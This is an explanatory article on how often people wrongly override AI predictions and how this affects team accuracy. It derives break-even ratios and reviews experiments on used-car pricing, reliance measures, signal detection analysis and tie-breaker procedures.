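# When people override AI predictions: how often they are wrong, and what it does to accuracy

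## How agreement, overrides and accuracy are connected

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives a person a prediction or recommendation, and the person makes the final decision. For example, a judge sees a risk score before setting bail, a physician sees a suggested diagnosis, or a lender sees a forecast of whether an applicant will repay. A final decision that differs from the prediction is an override. Researchers call the person the human in the loop, and the usual argument for having one is that people will catch the AI's errors. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, describe this as a central promise of the arrangement, but add that in practice people often cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

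Whether the promise holds depends on how often overrides are wrong and whether the final decisions are more accurate than the AI's predictions alone. Simple arithmetic links the two in any task with two possible answers, whoever the people are and however the AI works.

### Four outcomes

Take a loan officer who goes through 100 applications. For each one an AI system predicts whether the applicant will repay, and the officer then decides whether to lend. Suppose the truth comes out in every case. (In real lending it does not, since an applicant who gets no loan never has the chance to repay.) The AI is right about 80 applicants and wrong about 20. The officer follows 75 of its predictions and overrides 25. Every decision then falls into one of four cells, named here much as Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, name them:

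| | AI prediction right (80) | AI prediction wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer follows it (75) | Correct adherence: 64 | Detrimental adherence: 11 |
| Officer overrides it (25) | Detrimental override: 16 | Corrective override: 9 |

With only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, so a corrective override always ends in a correct decision. Team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, is therefore correct adherence plus corrective overrides: 64 + 9 = 73%. The AI's own accuracy is correct adherence plus detrimental overrides, since those are the cases it got right: 64 + 16 = 80%. Subtracting one from the other removes correct adherence and leaves

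**team accuracy = AI accuracy + corrective overrides − detrimental overrides.**

In the example, the team's 73 correct decisions equal the AI's 80, plus 9 for correct overrides, minus 16 for wrong ones. Only overrides can make the team's accuracy differ from the AI's. The 11 cases of detrimental adherence are missed opportunities to correct the AI, but the AI alone would have made the same 11 mistakes. Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. The officer's are right 9 times in 25, or 36%, so the team makes seven fewer correct decisions than the AI would alone.

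Schoeffer and colleagues prove the same condition and call any gain over the AI alone "complementarity". The word often has a stricter meaning, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either one alone. The difference matters when the person is more accurate than the AI, because the team can then do better than the AI alone but worse than the person alone.

The condition is slightly looser when there are three or more possible answers. A physician who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy rises when the overrides that correct a wrong prediction outnumber those that replace a correct prediction with a wrong one, and this can happen even if fewer than half of all overrides end in a correct decision. For numerical estimates, such as a price, accuracy is measured by distance from the true value, so overrides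 can't simply be counted as right or wrong.

### The break-even ratio

The loan officer overrides 9 of the 20 wrong predictions (45%) and 16 of the 80 correct ones (20%). She is more than twice as likely to override a wrong prediction as a correct one, so she is doing better than guessing. Her overrides still lower accuracy because there are four times as many correct predictions as wrong ones, and she ends up overriding more of them.

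To make this general, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *w* the share of its wrong predictions that the person overrides, and *c* the share of its correct predictions that the person overrides. Corrective overrides then make up (1 − *a*) × *w* of all decisions and detrimental overrides make up *a* × *c*. The corrective ones are more numerous when

***w* / *c* > *a* / (1 − *a*).**

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. Overriding raises accuracy only if a person is more than that many times as likely to override a wrong prediction as a correct one. The ratio is 3 for an AI that is right 75% of the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. For the loan officer it is 4, but she is only 2.25 times as likely to override a wrong prediction as a correct one, so her overrides lower accuracy.

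The ratio is hard to reach when the AI is very accurate. Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 30 of its 50 errors (60%) but also overrides 38 of its 950 correct predictions (4%). The ratio of those two rates is 15, below the 19 needed to break even, so the final decisions contain eight more errors than the AI would have made alone.

A person's inclination to override works like a screening test for a rare disease. It tests for AI errors, with *w* as its detection rate and *c* as its false-alarm rate, and when errors are rare, even a good test produces mostly false alarms. If the AI is right 95% of the time, perfect overriding can add only five percentage points to accuracy, while careless overriding can take away far more.

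Psychologists found a version of this problem when they compared clinicians with statistical formulas. In their standard example, a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema doesn't account for broken legs, so an observer who sees a plaster cast should overrule it. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, wrote that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'". A clinician who overruled the formula only for broken legs would exceed almost any break-even ratio, because broken legs are common among the formula's failures and almost absent among its successes. Most of the facts that lead people to make exceptions are weaker evidence that the formula is wrong.

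The ratio is an average over all cases, and it treats every error as equally harmful. If an AI's positive predictions are less reliable than its negative ones, each kind has its own break-even ratio. A hospital may reasonably accept overrides that lower overall accuracy by causing more false alarms if they also prevent a few missed cancers. Whether it should depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which accuracy doesn't measure.

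### What an agreement rate settles

Studies often report the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's prediction. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately, eight of which reported the agreement rate. They point out that it does not measure whether people followed correct predictions or wrong ones.

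How little it captures can be worked out exactly. Let *r* be the agreement rate, so that overrides make up 1 − *r* of all decisions. If corrective overrides make up a share *k* of all decisions, the remaining 1 − *r* − *k* are detrimental. The accuracy identity becomes

**team accuracy = *a* + *k* − (1 − *r* − *k*) = *a* + *r* − 1 + 2*k*.**

Once the AI's accuracy, *a*, and the agreement rate, *r*, are fixed, only *k*, the share of decisions that are corrective overrides, can vary. It cannot exceed the share of AI errors, 1 − *a*, or the share of overrides, 1 − *r*. The smaller of these limits gives the highest possible team accuracy, 1 − |*a* − *r*|. The minimum value of *k* is zero if the AI has at least as many correct predictions as there are overrides, and 1 − *a* − *r* otherwise. In both cases, the lowest possible team accuracy is |*a* + *r* − 1|.

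A lending experiment by Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, shows how far apart these limits can be. Participants judged 12 loan applications with an AI whose recommendations were right for 8 of them. Someone who followed 8 recommendations and overrode 4 would have an agreement rate of two thirds, the same as the AI's accuracy. Team accuracy would be 100% if the 4 overridden recommendations were the wrong ones, but only 33% (4 of 12 decisions) if all 4 were right.

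If a person agrees with the same AI on 90% of predictions, their accuracy must be between 56.7% and 76.7%, because overriding a tenth of the predictions can change accuracy by at most ten percentage points in either direction. The paper gives a range of 43.3% to 77.7%, which is wrong.

Without further data, an agreement rate can establish only that a person overrides the AI too often. If a person makes more than twice as many overrides as the AI makes errors, most of the overrides must be wrong, because there are not enough errors to correct. Schoeffer and colleagues show that team accuracy can exceed the AI's accuracy, *a*, only if the agreement rate is above 2*a* − 1. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, anyone who overrides more than 20% of its predictions is certain to lower accuracy, however skilled they are. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the limit is 10%. There is no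 similar upper limit on agreement, since some gain remains possible at any rate below 100%.

If a person cannot tell correct predictions from wrong ones and overrides both at the same rate, expected team accuracy is *ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*). As long as the AI does better than chance, this rises linearly with the agreement rate and reaches the AI's own accuracy only when the person follows every prediction. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the person follows 70% of its predictions, team accuracy is 58%. An explanation or training session that only makes people follow the AI more often will therefore raise accuracy, even though they are no better at spotting errors.

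This is why Mishra and colleagues say that team accuracy cannot diagnose why a team succeeds or fails. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical example whose numbers fit an AI that is 70% accurate. People begin by following half of its predictions at random, which gives 50% accuracy. One change to the system lowers agreement to 30%, and people now override every wrong prediction along with many correct ones. Another change instead raises agreement to 90%, and people override only correct predictions. Accuracy is 60% after either change. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a person sides with the AI separately from how well the person picks the cases in which to do so. Its benchmark is someone who sides with the AI equally often, but in the cases where the AI has the greatest expected advantage.

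The agreement rate and team accuracy are far more useful together. If the AI's accuracy is also known, the equation above gives *k*, and the other three cells follow by subtraction. Schoeffer and colleagues did this for published experiments. In one by Liu, Lai and Tan on explanations, the AI was right 67.4% of the time, participants who saw static explanations agreed with it in 85.9% of decisions, and team accuracy was 61.5%. These figures imply that corrective overrides were 4.1% of all decisions and detrimental ones 10.0%, so only 29% of overrides were right. Participants overrode about 13% of the wrong predictions and 15% of the correct ones, so they seem to have had no useful sense of when the AI was wrong.

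The other experiment, by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, used a much weaker AI, which was right 57.1% of the time. Among participants who saw no explanations, corrective overrides were 21.4% of decisions and detrimental ones 19.0%, so overriding raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. They were about one and a half times as likely to override a wrong prediction as a correct one, and the break-even ratio for this AI was only 1.33. With the loan officer's AI, the same ratio would have reduced accuracy substantially. There was almost no gain among participants who saw explanations that highlighted task-relevant features, because their corrective and detrimental overrides were almost equal in number.

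Small gains over the AI's accuracy can also come from luck, so a small gain in a small experiment is weak evidence of skill. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right about 7 of 10 predictions, a person who picks at random which 7 to follow will be more accurate than the AI 18% of the time. Over 100 decisions, if the AI is right about 60 and the person follows 95 at random, the chance is about 31%.

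### When exactly one of them is right

The measures so far reflect a person's own ability only through their overrides. Many experiments also record people's unaided judgments. In 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave a judgment before they saw the AI's, which allows several further measures. Even without these, comparing a person's unaided accuracy with the AI's gives some indication of who tends to be wrong when they disagree.

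Sort the cases by who is right: both, only the person, only the AI, or neither. The person's accuracy is the share where both are right plus the share where only the person is. The AI's accuracy is the share where both are right plus the share where only the AI is. The cases where both are right cancel in the subtraction:

**human accuracy − AI accuracy = share where only the human is right − share where only the AI is right.**

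When only one of the two, the person or the AI, is right, the one that is less accurate overall is more often wrong. In a yes-or-no task, this applies to every initial disagreement, because one of the two answers must be right and the other wrong.

The identity implies that a person who is less accurate than the AI overall is also right less often across all their disagreements taken together, even if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the person is right in 70 cases of 100 and the AI in 80. If their errors overlap as much as possible, they disagree in 10 cases, and the AI is right in all 10. If their errors do not overlap at all, they disagree in 50 cases, and the person is right in 20 of them, or 40%. With other accuracies this share can come closer to one half, but it stays below one half as long as the person is less accurate than the AI.

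That applies to first judgments. An override is a final decision, and people can choose which of their disagreements to act on. In the case without overlap, suppose the person overrides the AI in 15 of the 20 disagreements where she is right and in 5 of the 30 where the AI is right. Of her 20 overrides, 15 are correct, and team accuracy is 80 + 15 − 5 = 90%. That is ten points higher than the AI's accuracy, even though she was less accurate than the AI and her first judgment was wrong in most of their disagreements. A person's lower unaided accuracy is a reason to expect most of her disagreements to be wrong, but whether most of her overrides are wrong depends on how she selects them.

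### Overrides and the people who make them

Even when most overrides are wrong, people who override often are not necessarily poor decision-makers. Suppose Anna and Ben each handle 100 cases with the same AI, which is right in 80 of each person's cases. Anna overrides 5 correct predictions and finishes with 75 right decisions. Ben overrides 10 predictions, of which 4 were wrong and 6 were correct, and finishes with 78. Only 4 of their 15 overrides are right, but Ben is more accurate than Anna even though he overrides more often.

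The opposite can also happen. If 4 of Anna's 5 overrides are right, her accuracy rises to 83, and if 5 of Ben's 10 are right, his stays at 80. Most of the overrides (9 of 15) are then right, but Ben, who overrides more often, has the lower accuracy.

Suspicion of people who often disagree with an AI is partly justified. If a person's errors are independent of the AI's, a less skilled person will disagree with a good AI more often. When the AI is right 80% of the time, someone who is right 60% of the time unaided will initially disagree with it in 44% of cases, and someone who is right 90% of the time will do so in 26%. If both acted on every disagreement, a high override rate would be a sign of low skill. But people do not act on every disagreement. A novice who lacks confidence may almost always defer to the AI, while an expert may override it whenever she sees a reason to.

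Differences in caseload also complicate the comparison. If a specialist receives the hardest cases, the AI may be right on 60% of her cases and 90% of her colleague's. She should override it more often than her colleague does, and she may still be less accurate. A fair comparison requires cases of similar difficulty, ideally assigned at random, and separate figures for how often each person overrides correct predictions and how often they override wrong ones.

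## Used-car prices: overrides that were wrong twice as often as right

An experiment by Mishra and colleagues provides data for all four cells, from 3,840 decisions. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars listed on mobile.de, a German sales site, were reasonable or too high. Each participant judged 16 listings, which came with photographs, the car's specifications and advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model.

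Three automotive experts set the right answer for each listing without seeing the AI's advice or the site's own price rating. The researchers then chose 64 listings so that the advice was right for exactly 48 of them and half of the cars were overpriced. Every participant got 12 listings with correct advice and 4 with wrong advice, so the break-even ratio was 3 for everyone. Because the researchers set the 75% accuracy themselves, it doesn't measure how well GPT-5.1 values cars.

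The researchers queried the model three times about each car: once with the photographs and the price, once with the specifications and the price, and once with everything. The last query produced the overall advice, which all participants saw. Beyond that, the display differed between four groups of 60 people:

- The first group saw only the overall advice.
- The second also saw the separate photo-based and specification-based verdicts.
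- The third saw the overall advice with a short explanation.
- The fourth saw all three verdicts, each with its own explanation.

### How often the overrides were right

Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of decisions. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so only 32% of overrides were right. The advice alone was 75% accurate, and overrides lowered team accuracy to 63.9% (75 + 9.7 − 20.8). Someone who accepted all the advice would have judged 12 of the 16 listings correctly. The average participant overrode about five times and judged just over 10 correctly.

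| Display | Corrective overrides (% of decisions) | Detrimental overrides (% of decisions) | Share of overrides that are right | Wrong advice overridden | Correct advice overridden | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 10.9 | 24.2 | 31% | 44% | 32% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 9.1 | 20.9 | 30% | 36% | 28% | 63.1% |
| With explanation | 10.0 | 21.1 | 32% | 40% | 28% | 63.9% |
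| With both | 8.9 | 17.0 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 66.9% |
| All participants | 9.7 | 20.8 | 32% | 39% | 28% | 63.9% |

Participants had some sense of when the AI was wrong. They overrode 39% of its wrong advice and 28% of its correct advice, so they were 1.4 times as likely to override wrong advice. But correct advice was three times as common, so they still overrode it about twice as often. For their overrides to be right as often as wrong, they would have had to override 83% of the wrong advice while still overriding 28% of the correct advice. At their actual rates, their overrides would have been right more often than wrong only if the AI had been correct less than about 58% of the time.

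The 39% comes from only 16 listings with wrong advice, and the listings varied a lot in difficulty. Another 16 could give a noticeably different figure, though one near 83% is very unlikely. The participants varied much less. Their scores differed about as much as chance alone would produce over 16 decisions, so a few reckless people can't account for the loss. Participants who rated themselves as more familiar with used-car prices overrode more of the wrong advice but were not detectably more accurate overall, presumably because they also overrode more of the correct advice.

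### Ordinary buyers and an expert answer key

All the participants had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but the researchers excluded professional dealers and appraisers. They were concerned that professionals would score too high for the displays to make a visible difference. The exclusion matters because the answer key was also written by professionals. An appraiser who agreed with those three experts on nearly every car would override most of the wrong advice and little of the correct advice, and would finish well above 75%. The experiment didn't test whether appraisers agree that closely. Its participants received £2.50 however well they did, and never learned which of their answers were correct.

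The answer key consists of experts' judgments about whether each asking price was reasonable. No later event can confirm those judgments, as repayment or default does for a prediction about a loan. If the experts misjudged any of the 16 cars on which the AI was scored as wrong, participants who followed the AI on those cars were marked wrong for good decisions.

A bigger limitation is that no group judged the cars without AI. Overriding lowered participants' accuracy to 64%, 11 percentage points below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every prediction, but we can't tell whether they would have scored higher or lower than 64% on their own. Mishra and colleagues describe the AI as more likely to be correct than the average participant, but they only measured participants' accuracy with the advice on screen.

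Other experiments did record unaided judgments. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to predict strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed-daters would want to meet again. People in the main study were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice, and each AI that then advised them was right 70% of the time. A similar gap would not be surprising for car prices, but nobody measured it.

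On the cars for which the advice was wrong, participants were right only 39% of the time, which is worse than chance. The advice may have drawn them towards the wrong answer, or the same cars may have misled both the people and the AI. It is hard to tell which without a group that judged those cars unaided.

### Why richer displays raised accuracy

Team accuracy was 61.8% in the group that saw only the overall advice and 66.9% in the group that saw all three verdicts with explanations. The second group was more accurate because it followed the AI more often. It caught fewer of the AI's mistakes, overriding 35% of the wrong advice instead of 44%. The share of correct advice it followed was 9.6 percentage points higher, and the share of wrong advice it followed was 8.4 points higher. Because three quarters of the advice was correct, following the AI more often added many more right decisions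 than it took away.

When an AI is right 75% of the time, agreeing with it one percentage point more often, regardless of whether it is right, adds half a point of accuracy. People agreed with the AI 64.9% of the time with the plainest display and 74.1% with the richest. That 9.2-point difference accounts for 4.6 of the 5.1 points of accuracy gained.

In a stricter calculation, where people made fewer overrides but were still right in 31% of them, accuracy would have risen by about 3.5 points. The rest of the gain would have come from the share of right overrides rising from 31% to 34%, a difference small enough to be chance in groups of this size. By either calculation, most of the gain came from following the AI more often. The group with the richest display was still eight points less accurate than the AI alone.

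Mishra and colleagues also estimated the effect of each addition on its own. Explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 points, which narrowly met the threshold they had registered in advance. The separate verdicts raised it by 2.2 points, which did not meet it.

The experiment doesn't show that explanations helped people follow advice selectively, because the researchers found no reliable difference between their effects on following correct advice and on following wrong advice. With explanations, participants followed 75% of the correct advice instead of 70%, and overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice instead of 40.0%. The second change could easily be chance, but the experiment had only a third as many decisions with wrong advice as with correct advice, which made a change there harder to detect.

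This is unsurprising given how the researchers produced the explanations. They had the model write a sentence or two supporting each verdict, and they barred the explanation of the overall advice from mentioning any conflict between the photographs and the specifications. When the verdict was wrong, participants therefore read reasons to accept it. Mishra and colleagues suggest that this kind of transparency shows how a system reached its advice without adding evidence about the car, so people have little to check the advice against.

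### When the two assessments agreed

The photo-based and specification-based verdicts agreed for half of the listings and conflicted for the other half. The researchers made the overall advice 75% accurate in both halves, so it was no more likely to be right when the verdicts agreed.

The researchers expected the separate verdicts to help most when the two conflicted, because people could take the conflict as a warning. But on cars where the verdicts conflicted, participants followed about 69% of the correct advice and overrode about 46% of the wrong advice, whether or not they saw the separate verdicts.

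When the verdicts on a car agreed, showing them to participants reduced overrides of correct advice from 29% to 20% and overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%. Both rates fell by about a third, so participants were no better at telling good advice from bad. Accuracy on these cars still rose by 3.8 points, because most of the overrides this prevented would have been wrong. But participants also accepted more of the AI's errors, 75% instead of 62.5%.

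Participants couldn't have known that agreement was uninformative, and in everyday life, sources that agree are often more likely to be right. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, some participants received advice from three AIs. On the income task, their final answers matched the AIs' majority answer 97% of the time when all three agreed and 73% when they were split. The AIs were also more accurate when they all agreed, so some of the extra trust was deserved.

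But when participants' own first answer was right and most of the panel was wrong, they kept their answer 60% of the time when the panel was split but only 21% of the time when it was unanimous. Mishra and colleagues add that agreement persuades people even when it is unrelated to accuracy.

Agreement between parts of a single AI system is especially easy to overrate. Both verdicts on each car came from GPT-5.1, so they could share mistaken assumptions about what cars are worth. In four experiments, *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) found that people were as confident in a conclusion when the sources agreeing on it all relied on one primary source as when they were independent primary sources.

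The lack of response to conflict between the verdicts is harder to generalise. Conflict did not predict errors in this experiment, so participants lost nothing by ignoring it. Even if it had predicted errors, they could not have learned to use it without feedback. When the display hid the separate verdicts, participants still overrode more of the wrong advice on cars where the verdicts conflicted (46%) than on cars where they agreed (37.5%). Those cars may have looked odd to people as well, but each group contained only eight cars with wrong advice, which is too few to be sure.

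People do respond to some kinds of disagreement. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with advice from an AI, and some also saw a second opinion on every review. Those who did overrode more of the AI's wrong advice but also more of its correct advice, and their accuracy did not change significantly. The results were similar whether participants were told the second opinion came from another person or from another AI. Lu and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement largely to second opinions that disagreed with the AI when it was right.

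By the break-even ratio, overriding a 75%-accurate AI at every such conflict would raise accuracy only if a conflict were more than three times as likely when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

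## Ten datasets: what people do when their first judgment conflicts with the AI's

Because the car experiment had no unaided judgments, we can't tell how much its participants were misled by wrong advice. Many experiments avoid this problem by having each person judge the case alone, then see the AI's answer, and then keep or change their first judgment.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, took this procedure from psychologists' research on advice between people. They argue that a final answer matching a correct prediction is ambiguous, because the person may have recognised good advice or may already have held that view. Wrong answers are ambiguous in the same way, since bad advice harms a physician who gives up a correct diagnosis because of it, but not one who would have missed the disease anyway.

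Recording people's first judgments also allows a more demanding benchmark. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* can use these judgments and the AI's predictions to estimate how accurate the final decisions would be if someone combined the information in both as well as possible. Without the first judgments, the final decisions can only be compared with the AI's predictions.

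### Measures that start from a disagreement

Four measures are based on a person's first judgment. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used all four to study 249 people who answered logic questions with an AI's help.

| Measure | Cases it covers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | All initial disagreements | Share in which the person changes to the AI's answer |
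| Accuracy under initial disagreement | All initial disagreements | Share in which the final answer is correct |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Person wrong at first, AI right | Share in which the person adopts the AI's answer |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Person right at first, AI wrong | Share in which the person keeps the first answer |

The switch fraction has the same weakness as the agreement rate, since it doesn't depend on who was right. Accuracy under initial disagreement does depend on that, but it combines errors from rejecting good advice with errors from accepting bad advice. RAIR and RSR separate the two, and a person who always knew when to change her mind would score 100% on both.

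All four leave out cases where the first judgment and the AI's answer agree. If a person thinks a hotel review is fake, the AI labels it fake, and her final answer is "fake", she may have relied on the AI, on herself or on both. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) excludes such cases for this reason. Occasionally someone changes an answer that matches the AI's, but then she has followed neither the AI nor her own first judgment.

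Raees and Papangelis found an older convention in about ten of their 22 experiments. It counts every wrong final answer that matches the AI's as over-reliance, even if the person gave that answer before seeing any advice.

In a yes-or-no task, if people keep the answers that the AI confirms, every override is an initial disagreement that the person maintained. RSR is then the share of possible corrective overrides that people make, and 100% minus RAIR is the share of possible detrimental overrides that they make. When a task has more than two possible answers, the person and the AI can also give different wrong answers. Those cases count towards the switch fraction but not towards RAIR or RSR.

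Either rate is easy to misread on its own. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews, using 16 reviews chosen so that the AI was correct on half of them. Participants who saw no explanations had an RSR of 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But their RAIR was only 30%. When the AI contradicted them, they adopted 28% of its wrong advice and 30% of its correct advice, so they mostly kept their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong.

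Participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI had a RAIR of 39% and an RSR of 69%. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI, because RSR did not fall significantly. The evidence for this is thin, because RAIR rose about seven points more than RSR fell, and that difference could easily be chance when each of the four rates has a standard error of about three points.

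In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations had a less ambiguous effect. People took correct advice more often than with feature-based explanations (higher RAIR), and took incorrect advice more often than with no explanation (lower RSR).

### What people did with opposing advice

The largest set of results comes from *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed ten datasets from earlier experiments. The datasets contain 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Dermatologists judged skin lesions, and endoscopists judged growths in colonoscopy videos. Members of the public judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, whether hotel reviews were genuine, whether videos were deepfakes, whether political headlines were true, and whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI systems' accuracy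 averaged 77%, ranging from 52% on the headlines to 87% on the hotel reviews.

The first judgment conflicted with the AI's answer in about a third of cases. The AI was right in 21% of all cases and wrong in 13% (the two add up to slightly more than a third because of rounding). People adopted correct opposing advice 34% of the time and kept a correct judgment 80% of the time. For every 100 cases, that works out as follows:

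| Initial disagreements | Cases | Person adopts the AI's answer | Person keeps own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 21 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| AI wrong | 13 | 2.6 | 10.4 |

People kept their first judgment in about 24 disagreements and were right in 10.4 of them, or 43%. They changed their minds in about 10 cases, and 73% of those changes were improvements. On these figures, people alone would be right 69% of the time (the AI's 77%, plus the 13 cases that only people got right, minus the 21 that only the AI got right). Advice raised this to 73.5% because most of the changes were improvements. Accuracy stayed below the AI's because people were wrong in most of the cases where they kept their first judgment.

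The break-even ratio for an AI that is right 77% of the time is 3.3. People in these datasets overrode about 45% of all wrong predictions and 18% of all correct ones, a ratio of 2.5. That is higher than the 1.4 in the car experiment but still below break-even.

These estimates are all pooled and rounded, and some rest on indirect evidence. In six datasets, the same people judged the same cases with and without the AI. In two of those six, both on colonoscopy, the two judgments were at least two weeks apart, so "keeping" a judgment there means reaching it again. In the other four of the ten datasets, different people worked with and without advice, and Berger and colleagues inferred how many had changed their minds by comparing the two groups' answers.

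For that inference, Berger and colleagues recorded an adoption rate of zero for any case where everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI, although nobody had any opposing advice to adopt. This pulls the averages down, so the true figure for correct advice may be somewhat above 34%. They also counted an AI's "unsure" as a wrong answer. The language model that checked the headlines answered "unsure" for about 65% of the true ones, which gave people no answer to adopt.

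Other evidence fits the pattern that people seldom give up a first judgment. In a study by He and colleagues, participants who overestimated their own scores relied on the AI less than the others did. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate but did not significantly improve their use of advice, and those who had underestimated themselves used the advice less well afterwards.

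*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which 27 people initially disagreed with the AI. The more confident they were in an answer, on a five-point scale, the lower their odds of switching to the AI's (odds ratio 0.58), even after adjusting for who was right. Keeping confident answers helps only to the extent that they are more often correct.

People who answer before seeing the AI's advice may defend their answer more than people who see the advice at once, so these experiments could exaggerate how reluctant people are to change their minds in ordinary use. Some researchers propose having physicians answer first to keep them from deferring too much to AI.

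### Telling good advice from bad, and being willing to take it

Suppose one person adopts 34% of the correct advice and 20% of the wrong advice that contradicts her first judgment, while another adopts 58% and 41%. The second person may simply be more willing to change her mind, without being any better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

Berger and colleagues separate these two traits with signal detection theory, a standard method for studying decisions under uncertainty. They start from the two adoption rates. The hit rate (HR), which equals RAIR, is the share of correct opposing advice that a person adopts. The false-alarm rate (FAR), which equals 100% minus RSR, is the share of wrong opposing advice that the person adopts.

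The next step links these rates to accuracy. Let *p* be the person's unaided accuracy and *a* the AI's. If their errors are independent, and if people never change an answer that the AI confirms, then

**team accuracy = *pa* + *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − FAR) + (1 − *p*)*a* × HR.**

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI were both right from the start. The second covers correct judgments that the person kept despite wrong advice, and the third covers wrong judgments that the person changed after correct advice.

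To get from the two rates to the two traits, the model assumes that each piece of opposing advice leaves the person with an impression of how credible it is. The impressions vary from case to case along a bell curve. Correct advice has its own curve, with the same spread but a higher average. The person adopts any advice whose credibility exceeds some threshold. Her ability to discriminate, *d*′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Her response bias, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive *c* means that she is reluctant to take advice, and a negative *c* means that she takes it readily. The formulas are

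***d*′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)** and ***c* = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]**,

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve.

For the pooled rates, z(0.34) is −0.41 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so *d*′ is about 0.43 and *c* about 0.63. This *d*′ is low, so a person given one correct and one wrong piece of opposing advice would find the correct one more credible only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. This value of *c* indicates a marked reluctance to take advice.

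According to the model, people's accuracy would rise from 73.5% to about 76% if they were no better at telling good advice from bad but had no bias for or against the AI's advice. With the best possible threshold for accepting advice, they would adopt 91% of the correct opposing advice and 82% of the wrong advice, and reach about 77.5%. That is only half a percentage point better than accepting everything the AI recommends, because people have so little ability to tell good advice from bad.

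Better discrimination would help more. If people stayed as reluctant to adopt the AI's advice as they were, *d*′ would have to rise to a little over 1 for their accuracy to match the AI's. They would then adopt about 46% of the correct opposing advice and 12% of the wrong advice.

The relative importance of the two problems varied greatly between datasets. On the hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they could have gained a great deal just by taking more advice, without getting better at judging it. On the book reviews, people alone were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. They already had little bias toward accepting or rejecting advice, so only getting better at telling good advice from bad would have helped. Explanations had no consistent effect on this bias or on how well people judged advice. People who were better at the task were not systematically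 better at judging advice.

### A tie-breaker who has not seen the AI's answer

If people judge advice poorly, an alternative is to use a procedure that doesn't require them to judge it. In what Berger and colleagues call a hybrid confirmation tree, one person and the AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides the case without seeing the AI's answer. In a yes-or-no task, this amounts to a majority vote among two people and the AI, except that the second person votes only when needed.

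Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure for this comparison, rather than running it live, by pairing the unaided judgments already in the datasets in every possible way. A real tie-breaker might behave differently if she knew that every case she received was disputed.

Across the ten datasets, the tie-breaker was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person advice (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). The estimate was positive in every dataset, but the interval included zero in four of them (beer reviews, headlines, the smaller skin dataset and the less experienced endoscopists).

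| Dataset | AI accuracy | Gain over advice (points) | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, genuine or fake | 87% | 6.7 | 49% |
| Rearrest | 67% | 5.8 | 38% |
| Skin lesions, 20 dermatologists | 83% | 4.7 | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | 4.6 | 42% |
| Skin lesions, 109 clinicians | 80% | 3.3 | 33% |
| Political headlines | 52% | 3.0 | 48% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | 2.2 | 20% |
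| Book reviews | 84% | 2.2 | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 79% | 1.1 | 25% |
| Beer reviews | 84% | 0.3 | 30% |

The gain came entirely from cases in which the AI was right, where the tie-breaker procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than advice. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was 11.9 points less accurate than advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people working without AI. The gain outweighed the loss because the AI was right more than three times as often as it was wrong.

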